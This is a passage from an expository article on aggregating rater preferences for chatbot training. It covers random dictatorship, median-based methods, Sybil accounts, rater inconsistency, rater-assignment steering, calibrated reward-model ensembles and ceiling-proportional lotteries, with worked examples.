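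This worst case requires a majority that cares very little. If the ten honest raters each gave accuracy a weight of 1, response a would have a total of about 10 and the lie would fail. The worst case also requires a method that adds up strengths of preference, and neither the Borda rule nor random dictatorship does this.

A developer who can't prove that a method is truthful might test it by searching for profitable lies. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a review of voting rules and auctions that neural networks learn from data, An and Du (2026) point out that this search can miss the best lie. A learned auction may therefore look truthful during training and then fail against a more thorough search.

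### Taking the median of the raters' weights

Kleine Buening and colleagues also proved that any fully strategyproof method can lose most of the achievable welfare in the worst case. They therefore designed a method that allows a small gain from lying, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a rater's observed choices most probable. The method has four steps:

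1. Estimate each rater's weights separately from that rater's own comparisons.
2. Draw a region around each estimate that very probably contains the weights the rater reported. More comparisons make the region smaller.
3. Choose one point from each region and, for every feature, take the median of the raters' weights. Repeating this for all possible choices gives a set of plausible medians.
4. Score each policy by the utility it would deliver under the least favourable of these medians, and pick the policy with the highest score.

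With accurate estimates, this method would keep the liar in the bullet-point example from gaining. The median weight is 0.1 for accuracy and 0 for bullet points, whatever the eleventh rater says, so the policy gives response a.

The general proof assumes that a policy can adjust the average amount of each feature independently of the others. The best policy then uses as much as possible of every feature with a positive median weight and as little as possible of every feature with a negative one, so only the sign of the median matters. A rater who wants more humour already counts on the positive side, and exaggerating cannot change the median's sign. In effect, raters hold a separate majority vote on each feature, which is truthful for the same reason as voting by issues. This produces a single compromise policy with no lottery.

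If the developer knew everyone's reported weights exactly, every rater would do best to report honestly. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that this remains true when the developer must estimate the other raters' weights but knows the rater's own. A rater can gain slightly by lying when the developer must estimate that rater's weights too, because an error might put the rater on the wrong side of a median. Somebody with a mild taste for humour could then benefit from exaggerating it.

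A rater can gain at most a constant times κ√(d/n) by misreporting, ignoring logarithmic terms, where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per rater. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound. The factor κ is small if the rater's comparisons provide good information about every policy that training might produce. Ordinary accuracy guarantees need good information only about the best policy, but this bound needs it about all of them because a lie could push training towards any one.

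The loss of welfare has a separate bound of roughly √(d/k) + k√(d/n), times constants and a coverage factor, where k is the number of raters, d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons each rater makes. The second term grows with the number of raters. With 40 raters, ten features and 1,000 comparisons per rater, it is 40 × √(10/1,000), or 4, before the constants. If utilities are between 0 and 1, a bound that large guarantees nothing. The method could still do well in practice, since the bound describes the worst case.

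The first term, √(d/k), depends on the median approaching the average as raters are added. This is reasonable if opinions are spread evenly around the average, but many disagreements are lopsided. Suppose 60% of raters give a feature a weight of −0.1 and 40% give it a weight of 1. The average is 0.34 and the median is −0.1, however many raters there are. The method would then remove the feature because a majority slightly dislikes it, even though a large minority badly wants it. The guarantee also requires linear utilities, known features and raters who represent the population.

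A provider could instead use payments to encourage honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes Vickrey–Clarke–Groves schemes, which in their standard form charge participants for the loss their reports impose on others. It also covers schemes such as the Bayesian truth serum, which reward a rater's answers according to how they relate to other people's, without needing to know the correct answer. Random dictatorship needs no payments, which Kleine Buening and colleagues consider often impractical. Paying people simply for agreeing would also tempt those with minority views to give the majority's answer.

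### Evidence about real raters

The results so far show what raters could gain by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved their results without testing human raters, and there is little evidence that people actually misreport to steer a language model.

There is better evidence that people misreport for other reasons. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) cites research on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Many workers gave false answers to screening questions, such as those about their demographics or the devices they owned, to get better-paid work. The paper also mentions the "wet bias" of weather forecasters, who may overstate the chance of rain to gain influence over a combined forecast.

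Steering a chatbot through ratings is harder than lying on a screening question. A rater would need a rough idea of how the developer combines ratings and what other raters will say, and would have to care about a result that one person barely affects. An organized group with a stake in the answers would have fewer of these difficulties, so the lack of evidence of steering by hired contractors is only mildly reassuring for a system that invites ratings from the public.

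### Pacts, accounts and motives

A single person gains nothing by lying under random dictatorship if they have one account, a settled preference and a fixed chance of being drawn. The guarantee is much weaker without those conditions.

Even two raters can gain by misreporting together. Suppose one of A's supporters and one of B's supporters agree to name C as their favourite. A's supporter loses 1 − u if the draw picks their own ballot, but gains u if it picks the other's, which would otherwise have produced their worst answer. The same holds for B's supporter. With 100 equally weighted raters, each therefore gains (2u − 1)/100, which is positive if u is above one half. The agreement does little harm, since it moves probability to a compromise. It is also hard to sustain, because each member would gain even more by breaking it and reporting honestly.

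Random dictatorship also needs weights that don't depend on the reports, but a provider may want to give careful raters more influence. Hao and Duan give an example in which raters estimate the probability that a statement is true and the platform later learns the answer (1 if true, 0 if false). A rater gets a weight of 1 if their estimate is within 0.2 of the answer, 0.5 if it is only within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A rater who believes the probability is 0.6 can expect a weight of 0.3 if they report that belief, but 0.6 if they report 0.8.

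Hao and Duan prove that raters can also gain by misreporting under common weighting methods. Some methods estimate the truth from the ratings and give more weight to raters close to that estimate, so raters can gain influence by copying the majority. Another method, Hedge, reduces a rater's weight exponentially with their squared error, which encourages confident raters to overstate their confidence. Hao and Duan instead multiply the weight by 1 − α × (average squared error), where α is a small constant. Raters minimize their expected squared error by reporting their true beliefs, so honesty maximizes their expected weight. But this method only works if the platform eventually learns the correct answer, for instance from traffic sensors. A provider cannot measure whether people should warn their employers, so on questions of value it is safer to fix the weights before anyone reports.

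Raters can also get more weight by opening extra accounts. If one of B's supporters opens nine more accounts in the job-search example, B's probability rises from 35% to 44 out of 109, or about 40%, even though every report is honest. Under the Borda rule, C would still win with the same nine accounts added. A few fake accounts change the outcome of a single-winner rule only if the result is close, whereas under an equally weighted random draw every fake account increases someone's chances.

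In what computer scientists call a Sybil attack, one participant creates multiple identities. Merging accounts that submit similar ratings would punish honest people who happen to agree. According to *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), the content of reports can't always show how many sources the evidence has, because identical reports can come from independent observations and very different reports can be reworkings of a single one. The provider therefore has to check identities. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which discusses software agents that register many identities, recommends at most one root credential per person. It adds that the usual checks, based on official documents, phone numbers or credit cards, are hard to scale.

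Fake feedback is common where ratings are open and valuable. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined reputation scores for AI agents registered on blockchains. It reports that 81% of agents in one set of validly registered agents offering a service were affected by feedback flagged as coming from Sybil accounts. Among agents that also had other feedback, removing the flagged ratings lowered the median score by 15.9 points. This setting differs from chatbot training, but it shows that people do create multiple accounts when scores matter to them.

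A group that controls recruitment can shift the lottery without fake accounts. If a recruiter replaces 20 of A's supporters with 20 people who favour B, the draw gives B a 55% chance and A a 25% chance. Every rater is real and honest, and none can gain by changing their report.

Strategyproofness also doesn't address why a rater holds a preference. A manager who rates the job-search answers may favour A because employers benefit from early notice. Under random dictatorship, this manager does best by reporting A honestly, so the draw will include advice that serves managers at the expense of the people who ask. Honest reports show which answer a rater wants the system to give, which can differ from the answer the rater would want as a user. Someone who rates only for the money may have no preference about the policy. Under random dictatorship, that person gains nothing by answering honestly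 rather than carelessly, and careless answers take less time.

### Raters without settled preferences

Raters can report a preference honestly only if they have one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper on whether RLHF reflects genuine preferences, that raters often don't. They draw on decades of survey research showing that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, giving what researchers call non-attitudes, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

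Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They found 136 inconsistent pairs of 683 in PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot replies, and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms, one of ratings of how harmful prompts are. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

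Some of these differences could reflect real distinctions, because the items in most pairs were similar but not identical. But among 281 pairs of PluriHarms ratings whose prompts Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent in meaning, about 17% still differed by more than 30 points. Inattention is another possible explanation, but the researchers report that the inconsistencies persisted among raters who had passed attention checks.

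Such answers affect a lottery more than a majority vote. Suppose 30 of 100 raters have no view about the job-search question and pick a favourite at random. On average, they add ten percentage points to the probability of each answer. In a majority vote their ballots would tend to cancel out, but in a lottery a user receives a rater's arbitrary choice 30% of the time. Random dictatorship is still strategyproof, because a rater with no preference gains nothing from any report.

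The provider could exclude inconsistent raters, but this also changes the result. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the other half. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown whether such filtering improves reward models. Raters who knew about the filter could also keep their influence by giving simple, repetitive answers. A "no preference" option would avoid some of this trouble, but it would bring back the problem of ties.

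### Steering a model with honest ratings

Even if every rater is real, honest and sure of their view, whoever decides who rates what can influence the model. Wojtowicz and colleagues show why in a setting where each query has two candidate responses. Suppose the developer pools all ratings, fits one model, and lets it choose each response with the probability it has learned, without optimizing it further for high reward. If the mix of queries is the same in training and in use, the model has the same overall impact as a system that answers each query by picking one of that query's raters at random and following their choice. With noise-free answers, this training method is strategyproof, unlike methods that go on to maximize the learned reward. But each person's weight on a query is their share of its ratings, so whoever assigns the ratings also sets the weights.

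Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, tested how far such assignments can steer a model. To illustrate their basic idea, suppose Alice and Bob each rate one of two chatbot responses, one about health and one about politics. If Alice is stricter than Bob about health and Bob is stricter about politics, giving each the topic on which they are stricter will tend to produce more "unsafe" ratings than the opposite assignment, even though the workloads are the same and both rate honestly.

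For their main experiment, Liu and colleagues used DICES, a dataset in which many people judged whether the same chatbot replies were safe. Because the judgments already existed, the researchers could simulate each person having time for only a few items. A simulated collector used people's judgments of 100 earlier items to predict how each person would judge each new item. It then assigned people to items to maximize the predicted number of "unsafe" judgments, without changing each person's workload, the number of raters per item or the demographic make-up of each item's panel.

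After fixing the assignment, Liu and colleagues looked up the selected people's real judgments and averaged them for each item. They trained a small language model to predict these averages, then measured how many unseen items it flagged as unsafe. For comparison, they trained models on six assignments that ignored people's past judgments.

| Design | Raters | Items per rater | Change in share flagged unsafe (percentage points) | 95% interval |
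|---|---|---|---|---|
| First split of the smaller dataset | 104 | 3 | +63.13 | 48.48 to 76.65 |
| Second split of the smaller dataset | 104 | 3 | +5.02 | 0.05 to 12.70 |
| Larger dataset, few ratings | 144 | 3 | +8.88 | 5.02 to 13.05 |
| Larger dataset, more ratings | 144 | 9 | +6.11 | −2.58 to 14.06 |

In the first split, the choice of raters raised the flagged share from about 16% to 72% in an initial comparison with two neutral assignments. The effect was far smaller elsewhere, and the interval for the design with the most ratings includes zero. The initial comparison for that design had pointed in the opposite direction, at −5.54 points. The neutral assignments there also produced models that disagreed with one another on about 13% of decisions, so luck in assigning raters can matter too. Each estimate rests on only two or three training runs. The results show that a collector can sometimes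 change a model substantially, but not how large the effect would usually be.

The steering worked in both directions on a second dataset, in which 48 people rated the hazards in driving videos. Each person was assigned 18 of the 288 training videos, with three raters per video. A collector who wanted higher ratings increased the share of unseen videos flagged as highly hazardous by 12.47 percentage points (interval 8.64 to 16.93), and one who wanted lower ratings reduced it by 9.47 points (6.01 to 13.69).

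When workloads are fixed, a rater who is strict about everything adds the same amount of strictness wherever they are assigned, so the collector gains nothing from knowing about it. The collector does gain from knowing which kinds of content each rater judges more harshly. Liu and colleagues confirmed this by shuffling each rater's history so that past judgments no longer matched the right videos. The upward- and downward-steered models differed by 7.04 points on a 100-point hazard scale with intact histories, but by close to zero with shuffled ones.

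Liu and colleagues proved that narrow majorities can be reversed when each person gives only a few ratings. In their example, 27 people have fixed rankings of three answers, and each pair of answers splits them 15 to 12. Each person compares only two of the three pairs, so that every pair gets 18 honest ratings. By choosing who compares which pairs, a collector who knows the rankings can produce any pattern of majorities. One assignment reverses all three results, each by 10 to 8. Larger leads are safer, since no assignment of this size could reverse a lead of nine votes or more.

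A partial remedy is to limit the collector's choices. In the driving experiment, Liu and colleagues fixed half the assignments with a rule that ignored people's judgments and let the collector fill in the rest. The gap between the two steered models fell from 7.04 to 2.76 points, a reduction of 4.28 (3.48 to 5.12). With a different image model, it fell from 9.00 to 3.47. Reserving half the assignments thus removed about three fifths of the collector's influence without reducing the number of ratings.

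Requiring each person to rate a fixed number of items from each content group reduced the gap by 1.55 points for the driving videos, compared with arbitrary groupings, but did not clearly reduce it for the chatbot replies. The groups have to match the topics people disagree on, which a provider may not know in advance.

These experiments used a simulated collector and tested models that score content. An ensemble whose weights come from pooled ratings would have the same weakness. If the provider tries to match the share of raters who prefer each response, the collector can change that share by choosing whom to ask. An ensemble with a separate policy for each rater is less vulnerable because the provider can fix each policy's weight in advance, but the collector's choice of who rates what still affects how well the provider learns each person's views.

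Gibbard's theorem places no limit on those weights. A random dictatorship is strategyproof whether each of 100 raters has a 1% chance of being chosen or one of them has a 90% chance. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the weights concentrates power in whoever chooses them, and add that ordinary RLHF already sets weights implicitly through who gets to be a rater. They leave open who should decide. Liu and colleagues recommend that audits record how the collector assigned raters and what the collector knew about them, as well as how many people took part.

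## Learning an ensemble from anonymous comparisons

Random dictatorship requires only each rater's favorite answer, but most preference data don't include it. A typical dataset records that somebody preferred one response to another, but not who it was or what else they chose. Even when raters rank a whole list of responses, developers often split each ranking into separate pairs, as Halpern and colleagues point out in their survey. A provider can use such data to work out the pairwise shares, which are the shares of raters who prefer each response to each of the others, but it learns nothing more about individuals.

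### Different favourites behind the same shares

In the job-search example, 65% of raters prefer A (tell the employer now) to B (wait until resigning), 55% prefer C (wait for an offer) to A, and 65% prefer C to B. Some other populations of raters would produce the same three percentages.

| Ranking, best first | Job-search raters | Second population | Third population |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B | 45 | 10 | 10 |
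| A, B, C | 0 | 35 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 35 |
| C, A, B | 20 | 20 | 55 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 35 | 0 |
| **Favourites (A, B, C)** | **45, 35, 20** | **45, 0, 55** | **10, 35, 55** |

Random dictatorship would select C 20% of the time in the first population and 55% in the other two. It would never select B in the second population.

The percentage of raters who prefer C to A and the percentage who prefer C to B add up to 120. Raters who rank C first count twice in this total, those who rank it second count once, and those who rank it last don't count. The excess over 100 is therefore C's share of first places minus its share of last places. The data determine this 20-point difference but not the two shares themselves. C could have 20% of first places and no last places, or 55% of first places and 35% of last places.

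*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves with a three-rater example that no algorithm can compute random dictatorship from pairwise shares. In the first group, the raters' rankings are ABC, BAC and CAB. In the second, two raters report ABC and one reports CBA. Both groups prefer A to B, A to C and B to C by two to one, so an algorithm given only the shares must return the same lottery for both. But random dictatorship gives each answer a probability of one third in the first group, and gives A two thirds and C one third in the second.

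Extra assumptions can supply the missing information. If the provider knew that the job-search answers lie on a timeline, so that nobody ranks C last, C's share of first places would be exactly 20%, which would determine the shares of A and B. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) reports a similar result from a toy experiment. With the correct model of how the raters made their choices, training recovered different raters' separate preferences without any record of who gave which answer. But a provider can't check such an assumption against the pairwise shares alone.

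### Matching the shares with an ensemble

Because the true population can't be recovered, Halpern and colleagues pursue the more modest goal of pairwise calibration, which means finding any ensemble that reproduces the pairwise shares. Each member of the ensemble is a reward function with its own policy.

For a prompt x and two responses y and z, let p(x, y, z) be the share of raters who prefer y to z. Let q(x, y, z) be the total weight of the ensemble members that score y above z. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if

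average of (q(x, y, z) − p(x, y, z))² ≤ ε,

where the average is over prompts and over pairs of responses sampled from the starting policy. Because the error is squared, an ε of 0.01 corresponds to a typical gap of about ten percentage points between the ensemble and the raters.

Perfect calibration, with ε equal to 0, still doesn't determine the lottery. Each of the three populations in the table, treated as an ensemble with one policy per ranking, would match the job-search shares perfectly. Yet drawing a policy for each query would give C 20% of the time with one ensemble and 55% with the other two. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that an ensemble would ideally also match how often people rank each response highest in a larger set, but that these frequencies can't be determined from pairwise data.

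Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble can also be very hard. Halpern and colleagues consider a single prompt with m possible responses and suppose that the provider knows every pairwise share exactly. A perfectly calibrated ensemble then exists with at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 members, which is 4 for three responses and 46 for ten. But they prove that no algorithm can find one in polynomial time unless P = NP. Such an algorithm could also determine whether any population could produce a given table of shares, which would make it possible to solve the well-known hard problem of ordering the points of a network so that as few arrows as possible point backwards.

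Approximate calibration needs few members. Suppose the provider picks k raters at random and gives each one's reward function a weight of 1/k. For any pair of responses, if a share p of all raters prefer the first, the number of chosen raters who prefer it varies like the number of heads in k tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The expected squared error in the share is therefore p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). If the average error over all such random choices is at most 1/(4k), at least one choice must have an error no larger than that. So 1/(4ε) members, rounded up, are enough for an error of ε. For an ε of 0.01, 25 members are enough, however many raters there are.

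This proves that a small ensemble exists, but the provider can't build it this way without knowing the chosen raters' full reward functions. An ensemble of randomly chosen people would also represent the population's favourites fairly well because it is a sample, whereas an ensemble fitted only to pairwise shares might not.

### Training one member at a time

In practice, Halpern and colleagues build an ensemble with forward stagewise additive modelling, which adds members one at a time to correct the errors of the existing ones.

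1. Train a reward model to match the observed shares, rather than just the majority's verdict on each pair.
2. For every pair of responses, subtract the ensemble's current share from the observed share.
3. Train a new reward model on these gaps, so that it concentrates on the pairs the ensemble gets most wrong.
4. Add the new model and choose all the weights again to minimize the squared error. Then return to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of members or when the error on unseen data stops falling.

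The job-search example shows what can go wrong. If the reward models can represent any ranking, the first one ranks C above A above B, in line with the Borda scores. On its own, it gives 100% of the ensemble's vote to the majority side of each pair, while the raters are split 65–35 or 55–45. All three gaps therefore point towards the minority side, and the second model learns the reverse ranking, B above A above C. The best weights are about 62% for the first model and 38% for the second.

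This two-member ensemble is well calibrated, with a typical error of less than five percentage points. But if each policy always gives its favourite, the per-query draw produces C 62% of the time, B 38% of the time and A never, although A is the favourite of 45 of the 100 raters. Adding members could raise A's probability, but even a perfectly calibrated ensemble can give A a probability as low as 10%.

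Halpern and colleagues tested the method on four datasets in which several raters had judged each pair of responses. In one of them, PersonalLLM, the raters were ten existing reward models. The last column below gives the minimum error for a single model that always sides completely with one response. This minimum follows from the average size of the majority.

| Dataset | Pairs | Raters per pair | Average majority | Unavoidable error of a one-sided model |
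|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4 | 63% | at least 0.137 |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% | at least 0.058 |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% | at least 0.068 |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% | at least 0.026 |

The researchers trained eight reward models for each dataset, starting from Llama-3-8B, a small language model from Meta. On prompts held back from training, combining the first two to four models gave a lower error than any one-sided model could achieve. Improvement tapered off at around six models.

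The benchmark is easy to beat because a model that puts all its probability on one response cannot match a 63–37 split. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model would be a harder comparison, since it can also express such a split as a probability.

A share based on four raters is a rough estimate, but Halpern and colleagues show that this noise adds the same amount to every ensemble's expected error, so it doesn't systematically favour the wrong ensemble. They also prove that, given enough comparisons, an ensemble with low error on the training data will have low error on new data. The number of comparisons needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the ensemble and the complexity of its reward models.

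It is less clear that the members represent deeply different views. Halpern and colleagues had each reward model rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts, and found that the rankings differed considerably, though less so for the Reddit summaries. The differences are mild in the examples they print. For a question about whether the Bible is based on facts, the top-ranked responses are all cautious and neutral, and differ mainly in length, tone and emphasis. The researchers consider this a good sign, since the policies vary without contradicting one another. But these results give little evidence that the method would produce one policy whose answer is "tell them now" and another whose answer is "wait". For highly contested issues, the researchers think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer.

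Calibrated reward functions also don't guarantee calibrated policies, because training starts from an existing policy and keeps some of its tendencies. Suppose a reward function scores y above z, but the starting policy is ten times as likely to give z. If training multiplies the odds of y against z by e, or about 2.7, the finished policy picks y only 21% of the time when choosing between the two. The definition counts this member as a full vote for y, an approximation that improves as training pushes harder towards high reward.

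### Removing extreme members

A well-calibrated ensemble could contain a member whose policy most raters would reject. Halpern and colleagues measure this with a disagreement score, the probability that a member and a randomly chosen rater disagree about a random pair of responses. In the job-search example, the policy for the ranking CAB scores 38%, the lowest possible. The policy for ACB scores 42% and the policy for BCA 58%.

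They call a member an outlier if its score is above t × (the lowest possible score) + (t + 1)√ε, where the provider chooses t ≥ 2. They prove that outliers hold at most 1/(t − 1) of the total weight. The provider can remove all the outliers and still have an ensemble with an error of at most (√ε + 1/(t − 1))².

With realistic disagreement, these limits are loose. In the Reddit data, raters side with the majority 84% of the time on average, so even a member that always followed the majority would disagree with a random rater 16% of the time. If t is 3 and ε is 0.01, the outlier threshold is 3 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.1, or 0.88. A member that opposed the majority on every pair would score only 0.84, so no member could count as an outlier. The other datasets contain more disagreement, which raises the threshold further.

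The procedure in the proof can also remove members that aren't outliers. It sorts the members by their distance from the rest of the ensemble, then removes the most distant ones, up to a total weight of 1/(t − 1). Suppose the provider starts with a perfectly calibrated job-search ensemble, with weights of 45%, 35% and 20%, and sets t to 3. The policy that favours B is not an outlier, since its score is only about one and a half times the lowest possible. But the procedure removes it because it is the most distant member and its weight is below the limit of one half. The draw then gives A 69% of the time and C 31%, and the 35 raters who prefer B lose all representation. A provider that wants to exclude dangerous policies would do better to judge them on their content than on their distance from the majority.

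### Lying to a calibrated ensemble

Gibbard's guarantee applies when a random draw picks a person and the system follows that person's report. In a calibrated ensemble, the draw picks a policy that everyone's ratings have shaped. A rater can therefore gain by lying, even if calibration is perfect.

Suppose three raters have the honest rankings ACB, BCA and CAB, and the stagewise method is used with two members. Two of the three raters prefer C to A, two prefer C to B, and two prefer A to B. The first member therefore learns the ranking CAB. The second learns the reverse, BAC, and weights of 2/3 and 1/3 match every pairwise share exactly. Neither member ranks A first, so the ensemble never chooses A, the first rater's favourite.

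Now suppose the first rater falsely reports BAC.

| First rater's report | Members and weights | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | First rater's true expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACB (honest) | CAB 2/3, BAC 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2u/3 |
| BAC (false) | BCA 2/3, ACB 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

As before, u is the value of the middle answer. If u is below one half, the rater gains by reporting their least favourite answer as their favourite. This makes BCA the majority's ranking, and the second member, which exists only to correct the first, then puts A on top.

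A different way of choosing among calibrated ensembles would not solve the problem. If everyone prefers one answer to another, every member of a perfectly calibrated ensemble must agree, so the draw never selects the inferior answer and the rule is ex post efficient. By Gibbard's theorem, a strategyproof rule with this property must be a random dictatorship when there are three or more answers. Because the data are anonymous, the rule would have to weight all raters equally, and Kim and colleagues' example shows that such a rule can't be computed from pairwise shares. So any rule that uses only pairwise shares must either sometimes reward lying or sometimes select an answer that everyone likes less than another.

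Some truthful rules work with pairwise shares, including the lottery that gives each answer a probability proportional to its Borda score, but they have the second of these faults.

Training on pooled labels can be truthful when each query has only two possible responses and the labels are noise-free. When labels are noisy, raters can also influence the model through how consistently they choose. Wojtowicz and colleagues bound how far this moves the result from the truthful one, and the bound shrinks exponentially as raters become more decisive. Each rater contributes at most e^(−ηm) times their weight times the average size of the difference between two responses, where η measures how precisely raters choose and m is the smallest utility gap the rater sees between two responses. If ηm is 5, e^(−ηm) is below 0.7%.

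The three-rater case proves that a rater can gain by lying, but it is still unknown how much a rater could gain this way from a large ensemble trained on thousands of prompts. An and Du treat the wider task as mechanism design, in which the provider has to choose the incentives, the sampling of raters and the aggregation rule together.

### A lottery based on what the shares rule out

Kim and colleagues take a more direct approach, using pairwise shares to set a maximum on how many raters can like an answer best, although the exact number can't be determined from those shares. Anyone whose favourite is A must prefer A to both B and C. Only 45% of raters prefer A to C, so at most 45% can have A as their favourite. In general, an answer's share of first places can't exceed its lowest share in any head-to-head comparison. We can call this lowest share the answer's ceiling.

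In the job-search example, the ceilings are 45% for A, 35% for B and 55% for C. Kim and colleagues' policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its ceiling. The ceilings add up to 135%, so A gets 33%, B gets 26% and C gets 41%. Random dictatorship would give them 45%, 35% and 20%. C gets the highest probability under Kim and colleagues' policy because it could be the favourite of up to 55% of raters, as it is in the second and third populations above.

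Dividing by 1.35 also guarantees each answer at least 1/1.35, or 74%, of its true share of first places, whichever population produced the data, because no answer's true share is above its ceiling. Kim and colleagues call such a guarantee population-proportional alignment. A provider can compute its strength directly from the shares. With only two answers, the ceilings add up to 100%, so the policy gives each answer exactly its true share.

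With more answers, the guarantee can become very weak. Suppose there are M answers and raters split evenly on every pair. Any policy gives at least one answer a probability of 1/M or less. That answer might be the favourite of half the raters and the last choice of the other half, whose favourites are spread over the remaining answers. Its share is then one half, and it gets at most 2/M of that share, or 10% when there are 20 answers. Kim and colleagues conclude that no method based on pairwise shares can guarantee more than this for every population.

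Near-duplicates cause another problem. Suppose the chatbot has two wordings of A, and every group of raters is evenly split between them. Each wording has a ceiling of 45%, so the ceilings now add up to 180%, and the chance of getting some version of A rises from 33% to 50%. Under random dictatorship it would stay at 45%, because A's supporters would divide between the two wordings. According to the survey by Halpern and colleagues, near-duplicates are especially common among generated responses, which often cluster around a few ideas. The survey also describes a fix for ordinary reward models that gives less weight to responses in crowded regions, but somebody still has to decide which responses count as similar.

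The policy is not strategyproof, though Kim and colleagues limit what a group can gain. They assume that people who share a favourite care only about its probability. Such a group should always rank its favourite first, since a lower position could only reduce its ceiling. It can also lower the ceilings of other answers by misreporting the rest of its ranking, but not below the share of honest raters who like those answers best. The probability of the group's favourite therefore can't exceed

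ceiling / (ceiling + 1 − group's share).

For A's supporters, this is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.55), or 45%. They can reach it if they all falsely rank C last. Only 20% of raters then appear to prefer C to B, so C's ceiling drops to 20% and the lottery becomes 45%, 35% and 20%, the same as random dictatorship. The lie raises A's probability by 12 points but lowers C's by 21, so A's supporters benefit only if C is worth less than 0.5625 to them. If only ten of them lied, the lottery wouldn't change, because C's ceiling would still come from its comparison with A. C's supporters can't gain by lying, since C is already at its limit of 41%.

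More generally, no group can raise its favourite's probability above the midpoint between the group's share and 100%, a property Kim and colleagues call population-bounded manipulability. A group of 20% could therefore raise its favourite's probability to at most 60%. This guarantee is much weaker than that of random dictatorship, under which the group could never get more than 20%.

Kim and colleagues also include a setting that shifts probability towards answers with high ceilings. At the setting's extreme, the policy always gives the answer with the highest ceiling, which is the Condorcet winner if there is one.

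### Tests on films, colours and writing styles

Kim and colleagues first tested the policy on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films from the MovieLens dataset. They sampled 100,000 pairwise comparisons from the rankings, built a recommendation policy from them, and repeated this 50 times. The proportionality level is the lowest ratio, across all films, of a film's probability under the policy to its true share of first-place rankings. The win rate is how often raters prefer the policy's choice to a film picked uniformly at random.

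| Method | Win rate | Proportionality level |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 77.8% | 0 |
| Nash learning, which aims for the maximal lottery | 77.1% | 0 |
| Probabilities proportional to ceilings | 59.9% | 0.49 |
| The same method at its most concentrated | 77.8% | 0 |

The worst-served film got about half of its proper share. The average ceiling was about 19%, which for 20 films guarantees only about 26% of that share, so the policy did better than its guarantee. But proportionality made the policy much less popular, with a win rate 18 points lower than RLHF's.

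When a group of people who shared a favourite film misreported strategically, that film's probability rose by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF and 1.2 points under Nash learning. Under the new method, with a mild preference for high ceilings, it rose by about 0.09 points.

The results for language models are much weaker. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model, to answer ten questions about its favourite colour, with ten possible colours. They drew 10,000 comparisons from 1,000 simulated raters. The fine-tuned model's proportionality level was 0.088, compared with 0 for direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. But a model that picked one of the ten colours uniformly at random would score at least 0.1, because no colour can have more than 100% of first places.

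The second experiment used 52,000 prompts and two simulated groups of raters, with shares of 80% and 20%. In the expertise version, one group wanted answers for a primary-school pupil and the other wanted answers for a doctoral student. In the style version, one group wanted friendly answers and the other wanted unfriendly ones. Another language model, GPT-4.1, wrote the sample responses and classified the results. The new method reached a proportionality level of 0.14 for expertise and 0.50 for style, while DPO reached 0.13 and 0.38. In theory, two groups should allow perfect proportionality, which is a level of 1. Even a coin toss between the two kinds of answer would score 0.625, since the larger group would get its preferred kind 50% of the time instead of 80%.

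Shifting more probability towards answers with high ceilings had less effect here than in the colour test. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference largely to noise in the automatic classification, and they describe the experiments as initial evidence that the method can scale. The results show that the concentration setting works roughly as intended, but they do not yet show that a provider could use the method to give real groups their proper share of a chatbot's answers.

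### What each method needs to know

The methods differ in the data they require, and in what they promise in return.

| Method | Data needed | Guarantee | Can raters gain by lying? | Chances of A, B and C in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | Each rater's favourite | Exact shares of first places | No | 45%, 35%, 20% |
| Lottery proportional to Borda scores | Average win rates | Probability follows average win rate | No | 37%, 23%, 40% |
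| Perfectly calibrated ensemble | Pairwise shares | Exact pairwise shares | Yes | 10–45%, 0–35%, 20–55% |
| Probabilities proportional to ceilings | Pairwise shares for every pair | A computable minimum fraction of each share of first places | Yes, up to a limit | 33%, 26%, 41% |

The last method is demanding because a ceiling depends on an answer's worst comparison. If raters rarely compared that pair, a few unusual judgments could set the ceiling. A Borda score averages over all of an answer's comparisons, so it is less sensitive to any one of them.

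A provider that is still collecting data could avoid much of the problem by asking slightly different questions. With three answers, A, B and C, it can learn how many raters like C best by asking each one to compare C with A and C with B, then counting those who choose C both times. It needs to know that both choices came from the same person, but not who that person is. Asking raters to pick the best of the three would be even simpler.

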